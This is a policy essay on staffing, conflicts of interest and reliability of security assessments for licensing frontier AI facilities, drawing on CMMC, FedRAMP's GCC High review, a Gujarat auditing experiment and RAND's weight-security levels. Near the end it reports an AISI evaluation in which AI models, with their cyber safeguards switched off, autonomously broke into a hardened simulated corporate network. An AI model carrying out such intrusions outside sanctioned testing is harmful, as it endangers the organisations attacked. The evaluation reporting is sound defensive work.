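The Cyber AB has proposed a better approach for CMMC, a "delta" assessment in which assessors check only what has changed since the last full one. If four people spent three weeks on this at each frontier facility every quarter, the visits would take 1,920 person-weeks a year, or 48 staff. With a full assessment every three years as well, the regulator would need 80 people in total. That is fewer than the 96 needed for yearly full assessments with no visits in between, and assessors would inspect each new hall within months.

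The first round would be the hardest to staff. If the law gave all 40 sites the same deadline and allowed 24 weeks for the assessments, the regulator would need 160 people at once and far fewer afterwards. CMMC was heading for a much larger rush in November 2026. A regulator could avoid such a rush by giving sites different deadlines, starting with those that already hold the most valuable models. It would also have to watch for delays after assessors finish, where FedRAMP's old queue formed.

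### The experts a frontier assessment would need

A regulator could therefore find enough people for compute licensing, but not simply by hiring CMMC's assessors. Those assessors are used to checking whether a company like Harlow has closed former employees' accounts and trained its staff. Those checks matter at a frontier facility too, but several of the eight people on each team would need knowledge that a CMMC certificate does not require.

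One or two assessors would have to be skilled at breaking into well-defended systems. CMMC gives assessors little practice at this because it does not include an attempted break-in by outside testers. The Cyber AB wants to add one, but says such testing is costly and contractors often skip it. The testers would also need to understand the methods of foreign intelligence services, which are the most likely to steal a frontier model.

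Some assessors would have to understand AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. Model weights pass through the chips' memory and the fast links between them, and the chips run their own low-level software. An assessor who has only worked on office networks might confirm that the file servers are secure but not check whether weights stay in a chip's memory after one customer's job ends and another's begins.

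Another assessor would have to look for insider threats. An engineer who copies weights to a test machine may be allowed to do so, and theft can look exactly the same in the logs. The assessor would need to judge whether the company limits how much any one person can copy, requires a second person's approval, and would notice an employee who was in debt or under pressure from a foreign government.

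The number of these specialists would limit how many sites the program could assess. If each team needs one accelerator expert for the full 12 weeks, assessing 40 sites a year takes 480 person-weeks, or 12 full-time experts. Assessing each site every three years would take only four. Under the annual schedule, if three of the 12 experts resigned, the regulator could not properly assess 10 of the 40 sites that year, even with dozens of general assessors available. The obvious response would be to assess and certify those sites without an expert, and outsiders might not notice.

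Software could take over part of the work. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, explicitly covers the use of AI, though the Cyber AB says a person must still make the final judgment. AI tools could search months of access logs for unusual copying, so that the few specialists could spend their time on the results that need an expert. The same specialists would also have to check that the tools worked on the site's own systems.

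A regulator would have to recruit assessors well before the first licenses were due, because their background checks would probably take at least as long as those for CMMC assessors, which take several months. The regulator would also have to pay them from the start, since few experts would leave a good job to wait for a requirement that might be postponed, as CMMC's was. Many of the people who know the relevant chips best already work for the companies that make them or for operators that would need a license.

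## Conflicts of interest when the assessed company pays the assessor

Experts who left the AI industry to become assessors would still depend on it for their income if operators hired the assessing firms, as companies do under both CMMC and FedRAMP. Harlow Machining picks a C3PAO from a public list, agrees a price and pays it. The C3PAO knows before it starts that if it reports that former employees can still log in, Harlow will fail and may hire someone else next time.

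The C3PAO may also sell advice. It could assess a security plan that it wrote, or go easy on Harlow in the hope of being hired to write the next one. The accreditor is supposed to discipline lenient assessors, but it depends on fees that assessors pay. The Pentagon may need Harlow's missile housings badly enough to overlook a bad result.

These four conflicts need different remedies. If the government paid the C3PAO, the firm would have less reason to fear losing Harlow, but the Pentagon would still need the housings. Any of the conflicts can bias an assessment even if everyone is honest, because assessors often have to decide whether a doubtful control is good enough, and an assessor with a reason to be generous can give the client the benefit of the doubt every time.

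### How CMMC's rules treat each conflict

The regulation is strictest about firms that sell both advice and assessments. Under eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body*, the program's code of conduct must bar anyone from assessing a company that they helped prepare for CMMC within the past three years. A consultant who finished writing Harlow's security plan in May 2026 could not assess Harlow until May 2029. eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* also requires C3PAOs to keep records of their consulting clients for six years, so an investigator could check for violations. The ban does not mention a firm that certifies Harlow and then sells it advice, though the general duty to avoid conflicts of interest might cover that.

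The rules let Harlow choose and pay its assessor, but include safeguards against the resulting conflict of interest. C3PAOs must report results completely and accurately, and a certified assessor from outside the team must review each assessment. But the reviewer works for the same C3PAO, which would lose a client if Harlow went elsewhere. The appeals process doesn't help much with leniency, because Harlow can appeal a harsh finding to the C3PAO and then to the Cyber AB, but nobody involved in a lenient assessment has a reason to appeal it.

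The Cyber AB must show the Pentagon all its plans for raising revenue. Its directors and employees must disclose conflicts and wait a year after leaving before taking part in CMMC activities. The Cyber AB must tell the Pentagon about any new misconduct investigation within 72 hours. Only one accreditation body can exist at a time, so C3PAOs can't choose a more lenient one, but the Pentagon has no replacement ready if the Cyber AB does its job badly.

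Neither section deals with the Pentagon's own need for a contractor.

### The 2021 dispute over board members' businesses

Some of these rules address problems that the accreditation body had in its first years, when volunteers from industry ran it. Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* reported in 2021 that several of the body's directors also worked as cybersecurity consultants. One of them, Regan Edens, chaired the standards committee and had founded a company that advised contractors on CMMC. PreVeil published an interview in which Edens recommended PreVeil's encryption product. The interview originally mentioned Edens's position on the board.

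Edens told Nextgov that the mention was an honest mistake and that board policy did not prohibit it. The board's chairman, Karlton Johnson, said Edens's promotional work had fallen short of the body's ethical standards. Edens later left the board and declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *CMMC Accreditation Body board member Edens resigns*.

The most persuasive critic was Leslie Weinstein, a CMMC consultant, who pointed out that a contractor advised by a director of the accreditation body would have an advantage in any dispute with its C3PAO, because the contractor would know someone with power over the C3PAO's future. Weinstein had an interest in making this argument, having recently joined HITRUST, an organization that could have done the accreditation body's job. The argument is still a good one, and the body's existing ban on directors assessing companies did not remove that advantage.

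An earlier dispute was about the accreditation body's income. The body had no money from the Pentagon and relied on fees from would-be assessors and from consultants who paid to use the CMMC logo. FedScoop reported that two of its leaders had pushed for a "Partner Program" without the full board's approval. Under the program, the body could have taken up to $500,000 to promote companies it might later have to oversee. Both leaders, one of them the chairman at the time, left after the controversy. The Pentagon denied that anyone had forced them out.

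The Pentagon paid nothing under the contract, which exposed the accreditor to conflicts of interest. An accreditor without public funding has to raise money from somebody, and the people most willing to pay are those who want something from it.

### The Inspector General's audit of the Cyber AB

In its *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025), the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General later examined how the Cyber AB decides which firms, known as C3PAOs, may certify contractors. A firm has to meet 12 requirements. The auditors reviewed the files of 11 of the 48 C3PAOs authorized by September 2023. They found no problems with ten of the requirements, but every file had a problem with at least one of the other two.

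The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two C3PAOs. Its chief executive thought the documents might have disappeared during a move to a new computer system. The auditors considered this serious because the Cyber AB can expel a C3PAO for breaking the code, and without a signature it could not enforce the expulsion.

The Cyber AB had not verified that the heads of quality control at four C3PAOs were certified. The head of quality control is the person most likely to catch a colleague's lenient assessment. The Cyber AB told the auditors that it hadn't strictly enforced the certification requirement because it didn't think the job needed technical skills. Pentagon officials said they had explained the requirement, but only orally.

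The Cyber AB had not adequately checked staffing at any of the 11 firms. When a firm claimed to employ a certified assessor or quality lead, the Cyber AB asked for the person's work email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. The auditors pointed out that someone who had left would pass this check if the firm had forgotten to close the account, the same mistake for which Harlow lost five points.

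A sample of 11 is too small to give a reliable failure rate for all 48, but the email check was the Cyber AB's normal method, so the other files probably had the same weakness. The audit is weaker evidence about conflicts of interest, because the auditors did not examine any C3PAO's assessment of a contractor, and the lost files and careless check could easily reflect a small organization cutting corners rather than a conflict of interest. But the Cyber AB collects a fee when it activates a new C3PAO, so it had no financial reason to be more careful.

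The Pentagon wasn't checking the Cyber AB's work either. It planned to rely on the Cyber AB's future compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. The Cyber AB missed the original contract's compliance deadline of April 30, 2023. In November 2023 the Pentagon moved the deadline to two years after the new CMMC rule took effect, or December 2026 at the earliest. It said the first date belonged to the abandoned version of CMMC. That is reasonable, but the Pentagon also had little choice, since it had no other accreditor.

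The auditors found mistakes even in assessments that the assessed company did not pay for, so removing the conflict of interest would not prevent every error. They watched DIBCAC, the Pentagon's own team, assess three prospective C3PAOs, and thought two should have failed a requirement to disable inactive accounts. One of the two had only two employees and had not set how long an account could be inactive before it was disabled. DIBCAC's parent agency admitted the error in that case but disputed the other.

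The Pentagon partly agreed with the recommendations. It said the Cyber AB had confirmed that every authorized C3PAO had now provided the agreement and code of conduct, but the auditors wanted to see copies before closing the matter. The Pentagon promised clearer contract terms but did not agree to set up its own quality checks on the authorization process. It also said it couldn't require C3PAOs to employ people permanently, although the auditors had only asked the Cyber AB to look at employment records. In April 2026, DoD OIG still listed eight recommendations as open, including the ones on quality checks and employment records.

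### The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors

Nobody appears to have tested experimentally whether security assessors are more honest when someone other than the client pays them. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as contractors do under CMMC.

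The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, without the auditors knowing which. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen it, so the difference came from the system rather than from better auditors.

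Plants with the reformed audits also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had more reason to clean up once the regulator could learn their actual emissions.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A regulator who copied only the central pool, for example, might not get the same result.

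### Re-measuring security

The finding that the same firm reports differently depending on who hires it probably carries over to security, though the size of the effect may differ. An auditor in Gujarat could apparently invent a reading with little risk, while a C3PAO has to keep its working papers for six years and DIBCAC can override its result. Payment is also only part of the problem in security, because an assessor who never hears about Harlow's forgotten file server will miss it regardless of who pays.

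Repeat checks are harder to use in security assessments. An engineer can take a second reading at a chimney and compare it with the auditor's. But if one security assessor finds no open accounts for former employees on Monday and another finds one on Thursday, the first may have missed it, or the employee may have left on Tuesday. Honest assessors can also disagree about whether a control is adequate, as the Inspector General's auditors and DIBCAC did about inactive accounts.

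A licensing regulator could reduce this problem by having assessors save the account list, the staff list and the network settings on the day of the test, in a form that nobody could alter afterwards. A second team could then repeat the comparison with the same data. That would catch an assessor who lied or skipped the test, but it would miss a server that appears on none of the lists. The saved data would also be useful to an intruder, so the regulator might keep it sealed at the site.

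The regulator could also plant a harmless fault, such as an account for an invented former employee with access to nothing valuable, and see whether the assessors report it. This would be even better than a repeat measurement because the regulator would know the right answer in advance. A few people at the site would have to know about the account, and the check would be worthless if one of them warned the assessors.

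Neither method works well for questions of judgment, such as whether the company would notice an engineer under pressure from a foreign government. The regulator could have a second team interview the same people independently, but it would have to treat a disagreement between the teams as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of bias.

### How the government approved GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In 2026, ProPublica reconstructed its FedRAMP review from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The review is the most detailed public case of officials approving a product they felt unable to refuse.

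After a private assessor examined Microsoft's GCC High, the Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and began using it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypts data moving between servers. Members of the review team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy, but a former reviewer said it did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted.

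Microsoft paid its assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it privately about any criticism they did not want to raise with a client or put in an official report. A former reviewer said both firms used this channel in 2020 to warn that they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. The public can't tell which account is right, but FedRAMP probably would not have needed a private channel if it had trusted assessors to put all their criticism in their reports.

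In October 2023, after 480 hours of review, FedRAMP told Microsoft to start again. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what the Justice Department and the assessor had already found. The Justice Department's chief information officer, who had approved the product and whose department depended on it, sided with Microsoft.

A new FedRAMP team reviewed the product again in 2024. It covered only two of the many services in GCC High, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and fixed them. In its written summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" and noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

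Microsoft disputes this account. In a reply titled *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the Microsoft vice president responsible for Office 365 engineering, calls the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer says that long exchanges are normal for such a large service and that plans to fix remaining faults are a standard part of an authorization. Both points are fair as general descriptions of FedRAMP, but the post does not address the reviewers' written summary. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had never received that feedback, had provided comprehensive documentation, and knew of no private warnings from its assessors.

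GSA, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but it said that letting companies pay their assessors creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet ethical standards. It added that an assessor who runs into problems should record them as a formal finding. The Justice Department declined to respond.

The approval may have been the best choice left in December 2024. A refusal would have disrupted several agencies, and its conditions at least gave FedRAMP some continuing influence over the product. The more important mistake came earlier, when the government let agencies adopt the product during the review. By the time the reviewers reached a conclusion, Pentagon contractors were using it too. Paying Coalfire and Kratos from public funds might have produced franker reports in 2020, but it wouldn't have made the product easier to refuse in 2024,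 when the government's own reviewers had already recorded their doubts.

### Ten operators and five assessing firms

A typical C3PAO can afford to lose a client. In the spring of 2026, about 110 firms were completing assessments at a rate of around 3,100 a year, or about 28 each. Losing an average client would reduce a firm's annual assessment revenue by about 3.5%.

Frontier facilities would belong to perhaps ten operators. If five firms assessed them, each would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its assessment revenue. Adding firms would give operators more choice but would make each firm more dependent on its clients:

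| Assessing firms | Operators per firm | Revenue lost if one operator leaves | Extra work for the other firms if one is suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 11% |

The last column shows why two assessment firms would be too few. The regulator would hardly dare to suspend either, since the other would have to do twice the work. Even with five firms, it would hesitate. The government would need the assessors much as it needed GCC High.

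These averages understate the power a large operator would have. If one operator had ten sites and a firm's only other client had two, the larger operator would supply about 83% of the firm's assessment fees.

A big consulting company could cope better with losing an operator as a client, because assessments might be a small part of its business. But it would be more likely to sell advice, software or staffing to the same operators, and that work could be worth far more than the assessment. The regulator would have to look at everything the operator pays the firm, its parent company and its subsidiaries.

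The accreditor's finances would also be fragile. If its income came from equal fees paid by five firms, expelling one would cut that income by a fifth. The Cyber AB has more than 100 C3PAOs, so expelling one would cut its C3PAO fees by about 1%.

### Assignment and pooled fees in a small market

Random assignment by the regulator would remove the most direct threat, since an operator could no longer replace a strict firm with a lenient one. Random assignment is harder when firms also advise operators. Suppose each of the five firms had advised three of the ten operators in the past three years, and the regulator copied CMMC's ban on assessing recent advisory clients. On average, 1.5 firms would be ineligible for any given operator, leaving 3.5. If each firm had advised six operators, an average of only two would be left, and the operator could easily guess which firm would assess it.

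The regulator could avoid this by barring licensed assessors from advising any operator. In CMMC, where there are thousands of potential clients, such a ban would be a heavy restriction, and many small C3PAOs might not survive it. A frontier assessor would give up ten potential clients in exchange for guaranteed work from the regulator.

Pooled fees would support the ban. Operators would pay a levy, which the regulator would use to pay assessors at a fixed rate. If the program needed 96 assessors for yearly visits and each cost $400,000 a year including overheads (a guess), the total would be $38.4 million a year. That is $960,000 for each of 40 sites, or about 0.01% of the price of a $10 billion data center. The levy could also fund the accreditor, so the accreditor would not need fees from the firms it might have to expel.

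A fixed fee creates a different problem, because assessors make more profit by doing less work. In Gujarat, the fixed fee came with repeat measurements, so auditors who cut corners risked being caught. If a regulator introduced pooled fees without repeat checks, assessors might stop trying to please the operator but start doing as little work as possible.

Assessors could still hope for a job with a company they assess. An operator can offer an accelerator expert a much higher salary than an assessing firm can, and an expert who wants that offer may avoid antagonizing the operator. The CMMC regulation imposes a one-year waiting period on people who leave the accreditation body but sets no similar period for C3PAO employees who go to work for a company they assessed. A licensing regulator could add one, but a long ban would make it even harder to recruit the few specialists it needs. A one-year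 wait, paid for from the levy, might be a reasonable compromise.

### Rotation and repeat checks

Rotation would require an operator to change its assessing firm every few years. The outgoing firm would have less to lose from a harsh final report because it was about to lose the client anyway. It would also know that a competitor would soon examine the same systems and might find what it had missed. With five eligible firms and a change every three years, an operator that used each firm in turn would not return to the same one for 12 years. With only two, it would alternate between them, and each firm would have a reason not to embarrass the other.

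Rotation is riskier at a frontier facility than at Harlow because a new team has to learn a large and unusual site, and may miss more in its first year than an experienced team would. The regulator could reduce this risk by rotating one or two people at a time. That would preserve knowledge of the site but would not change the firm's financial interest, so it makes more sense once pooled fees are in place.

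Repeat checks would be the most useful addition, but with only 40 sites, the regulator would have few chances to compare firms. If it rechecked a fifth of the sites each year, it would visit eight, or fewer than two per firm, so one bad result could easily be due to chance.

The regulator could learn more by comparing many separate items at each site. If it repeated 50 tests at each of the eight sites, it would have 400 results, or 80 for each firm. It would then expect about 8 errors from a careful firm that gets 10% of such items wrong and about 24 from a lenient firm that gets 30% wrong. If the errors were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But one badly run visit can produce many errors, so the regulator would probably want two years of results before expelling a firm.

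The regulator could act on smaller problems sooner by withholding part of the fee, reassigning a site, or requiring training. FedRAMP, for example, placed Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation. These penalties matter in a small market because the regulator can use them without losing a fifth of its assessors.

The GCC High case also suggests a cheaper safeguard. Every assessment report could list the documents and access that the assessors requested but did not get, and the assessors could send the report to the regulator and the operator at the same time. If Coalfire and Kratos did have trouble getting information in 2020, the list would have recorded this without requiring either firm to accuse its client of anything.

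### When the government needs the facility

None of these measures would help much if the government could not bear the consequences of acting on an honest report. Suppose the assessors find that an operator has lost track of several copies of a model that a defense agency uses every day. Closing the site would hurt the agency immediately, while a theft might never happen. The official in charge would face great pressure to grant a license with conditions, as FedRAMP did.

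The regulator would have more freedom if it decided whether to license a site before anyone came to depend on it. It could forbid the operator of a new facility to bring in its most valuable models, or to serve government agencies, until the facility had a license. This would not work for facilities already running when the law takes effect, including some of the most important ones.

For existing sites, the regulator would need penalties short of closure. It could stop the operator from loading new models, limit how many people can access the weights, or impose a daily fine. The official who decides should also not work for an agency that uses the site. The Justice Department's chief information officer had a similar conflict when defending a product that the department already relied on.

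A conditional license could also expire automatically unless an official renewed it in writing and gave reasons. CMMC's conditional status already ends after 180 days if a company like Harlow hasn't fixed its remaining security gaps. Officials would find it much harder to let a license lapse at a site the military was using, but they would at least have to sign the renewal to keep the site open.

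## What passing an assessment shows about resistance to attack

Even a skilled assessor with no conflict of interest can report only that a site is compliant, meaning that it has the controls its standard requires. A site is secure against an attacker of a given strength if that attacker tries to get in and fails. Suppose Harlow Machining fixes all six of its faults and scores 110. It is now compliant, and a thief who guesses passwords will probably fail. But a foreign intelligence service that pays an engineer to photograph the missile drawings may well succeed, even if every control works.

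Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, drew the same distinction in September 2026. "Compliance doesn't equal security," Harper quotes Davies as saying. A licensing regulator would still want to infer security from compliance, and the inference depends on four premises:

1. The standard requires the controls that would stop the attacker.
2. The assessed boundary contains everything the attacker could use.
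3. The assessor sees the system as it really is.
4. Nothing important changes before the next visit.

If a regulator were 90% sure of each premise, and the premises were independent, it could be only about 66% sure of all four. The other 34% is the chance that the certificate gives the regulator no good reason to expect an attacker to fail. It is not the chance of a theft, because the attacker would still have to find the gap.

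### A documented failure of each premise

The first premise failed in 2020, when Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor in updates for Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. Security standards, including NIST SP 800-171, require organizations to fix software flaws promptly, which usually means installing updates. Up to 18,000 customers received the backdoor by installing the Orion updates, and the intruders went on to break into nine federal agencies, whose officials are supposed to authorize every system the agencies run. Prompt updating is still good advice against most attackers, but it did not protect customers from one who had already broken into the supplier.

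The second premise failed at Microsoft in 2023. Hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft key and used it to forge logins to the email of the State and Commerce Departments. The email service had FedRAMP authorization, but the key was meant only for consumer accounts, so someone assessing the government's use of the service had little reason to examine it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in 2024 that the hackers had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It recommended that FedRAMP hold special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents.

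DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the credentials browsers use to confirm a website's identity, is an example of the third. An outside auditor had certified it against a European standard. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false credentials, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. The security company Fox-IT investigated and found outdated software on the public web servers, a weak administrator password, and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. An assessor who had tested those servers should have noticed at least some of these weaknesses.

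The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. Equifax was certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. On March 7, 2017, the makers of a widely used piece of web software announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax did not fix the flaw on one of its websites, and from May intruders used it to steal the records of more than 140 million people. An assessor checking for known flaws in February would have missed this one because it had not yet been announced.

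These are famous failures, so they don't show how often certificates mislead people. Finding that out would require comparing breaches at certified companies with breaches at similar uncertified ones.

### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

No public study appears to make this comparison for CMMC or FedRAMP. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's planning for CMMC, not whether certified contractors lost less data. In 2021, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon develop measures of the program's outcomes. The Pentagon did so, but contractors have been earning Level 2 certificates only since early 2025.

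Encouraging figures from two other certification programs don't isolate the effect of certification. The British government reports that organizations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certification, make 92% fewer insurance claims. HITRUST, which certifies many health companies, says that only 0.59% of its certified environments reported a breach in 2024. Companies that seek a certificate probably already care more about security. HITRUST's figure also has no comparison group and depends on customers reporting their own breaches to the body that certified them.

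A better study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), examined self-attestation rather than certification. It matched US hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, which included a security risk analysis, with similar hospitals that had not attested, then compared how breaches changed in each group. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose before they fell, and the study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. Matching cannot remove every difference between the hospitals, but the pattern makes sense, because a list of basic controls helps against outsiders looking for an easy target and does little about an employee who already has access.

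Two further problems could distort a study of CMMC. Certified companies may detect more of their breaches because the standard requires them to keep logs, so certification could appear to cause breaches. The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion partly because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs. An investigator can also decide after a breach that the company was never compliant. Heartland Payment Systems had passed an assessment against the card industry's standard before thieves took data on more than 100 million cards. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant at the time of its breach. If a breach counts as proof of noncompliance, compliant companies will have a perfect record by definition. A fair study would have to use each company's status on the day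 before the breach.

The Pentagon could fairly soon study whether certified contractors have fewer breaches than comparable uncertified ones. Suppose 2% of the uncertified contractors have a serious breach each year. If certification had no effect, 2,000 certified contractors would have about 40 breaches a year, and if it halved the risk, they would have about 20. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. At the same rate, 40 frontier facilities would have an expected 0.8 breaches a year without any benefit from licensing and 0.4 if it halved the risk. The regulator could wait decades without learning from breach counts whether its license worked, so it would have to rely on tests instead.

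### Standards for documents and standards for model weights

The NIST security requirements that CMMC uses at Level 2 are mainly meant to keep documents confidential, so they do little to address an attacker who wants to alter a model or shut a site down. CMMC also still uses the February 2020 version, which NIST replaced in May 2024.

CMMC Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to counter patient, well-funded intruders, taken from the 35 in NIST SP 800-172, according to GAO. The 24 include a security operations center that works around the clock, a search for intruders who may already be inside, and a penetration test (an attempted break-in by testers) at least once a year.

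The Pentagon left 11 requirements out of Level 3, including two that a frontier facility would badly need. One is dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a critical operation, such as copying a complete set of weights. The other is enhanced screening of employees. A regulator that copied Level 3 unchanged would miss two of the best protections against an insider.

Even the full list of requirements is too general for the AI chips in a frontier facility. One requirement is to check the integrity of critical software, but an assessor would need much more specific instructions to apply it to the firmware (built-in software) of tens of thousands of chips.

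Limiting outbound traffic can also slow the theft of model weights, though it would be useless for documents. Harlow's drawings might fit in an email, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. Sending them out at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. If the operator limits total outbound traffic from the servers holding the weights to 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Neither NIST list sets such a limit, and a standard for frontier facilities probably should.

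### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a site could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
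| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels are a better starting point for a license than the NIST lists because each level specifies an attacker, so a regulator could choose the attacker first and then work out the controls. RAND also proposed controls for each level but called them preliminary, and thought that level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on how a data center could reach that level.

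Nobody appears to accredit assessors for RAND's security levels yet. An assessor could check whether a site has the controls that RAND proposed for level 4, but this would only show that the site complies with RAND's list. A state might still break in by a route that RAND did not think of.

The direct way to check that a site meets a level is to attack it with the resources the table lists for that level. Attacking 40 sites would cost up to $40 million at level 3 ($1 million per site), $400 million at level 4, and $40 billion at level 5. The level 3 total is about the same as a year of ordinary assessments on the estimates above. A regulator could afford realistic attacks up to about level 3. Above that, it would have to test parts of the defense separately and rely on expert judgment for the rest.

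### The December 2026 test network result

The table also assumes that a more capable attack takes more people and money. That was reasonable in 2024, but results that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 1, 2026 weaken the assumption. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help.

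AISI built the network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The builders did not plant a way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems, and had to take over the part used for research.

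GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In April, the best model had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts on a much weaker AISI network.

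Most of the test's conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for or responding to intruders. One of Windows' stronger defenses was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. But AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

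The builders had also misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. This makes the result less impressive as hacking but more relevant to certification, because an assessor who approves a good design can miss the same kind of mistake. The NCSC had helped review the network's architecture, but the mistake was in one device's settings.

The $168 attack cost less than RAND's limit for an amateur, but it involved original security research, which the table would place several levels higher. A regulator that used RAND's levels would have to define them by what an attacker can do rather than by headcount and budget, and update the definitions as AI models improve. The result does not show that anyone with $168 can rob a frontier facility, since AISI did not certify Zero Energy against a NIST standard, and a real site would have guards,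 a security team and far more machines.

It might have to do so often. Anyone, including attackers, can download open-weight models and run them without a company's safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI has warned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will keep up with the most recent jumps, so the delay could be longer. A three-year certificate issued this month would run until December 2029.

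### Why the basic controls still matter

The NCSC still considers a checklist of controls worth assessing. It saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, but found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so an organization that neglects basic controls has less time before someone exploits the gaps. For example, leaving a former employee's account open is riskier when software can try every account at every company.

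The NCSC is right about most attackers, and a license should require the basics. But the basics are only the minimum for a frontier facility, because the people most likely to steal a frontier model are also the most likely to find a weakness that isn't on any checklist.

### Visits, automated evidence and attempted break-ins

Suspending CMMC's third-party phase has not yet led to the continuous checks Davies wants, because a self-assessment every three years is also a point-in-time check.

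More frequent checks shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed. If a fault appears at a random moment and only a scheduled check would find it, it stays open on average for half the interval between checks. That is 18 months with a visit every three years, six weeks with quarterly visits, and 12 hours with a daily automated check. The software also keeps changing between assessments. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most large data centers use, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. At that rate they would fix over 36,000 in the three years between two CMMC assessments. Most would not matter at a particular site, but the operator would have to keep finding the ones that did.

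Automated evidence, as in FedRAMP 20x, is by far the best way to catch known faults that reappear. It would flag a former employee's still-active account within a day, but it would miss a server that isn't connected to the reporting system, a fault that nobody wrote a check for, or an intruder who has taken over the reporting software and made it send false passing results. Even a daily check is too slow to stop an attack that takes five hours, so the operator would also need people or software that could respond immediately.

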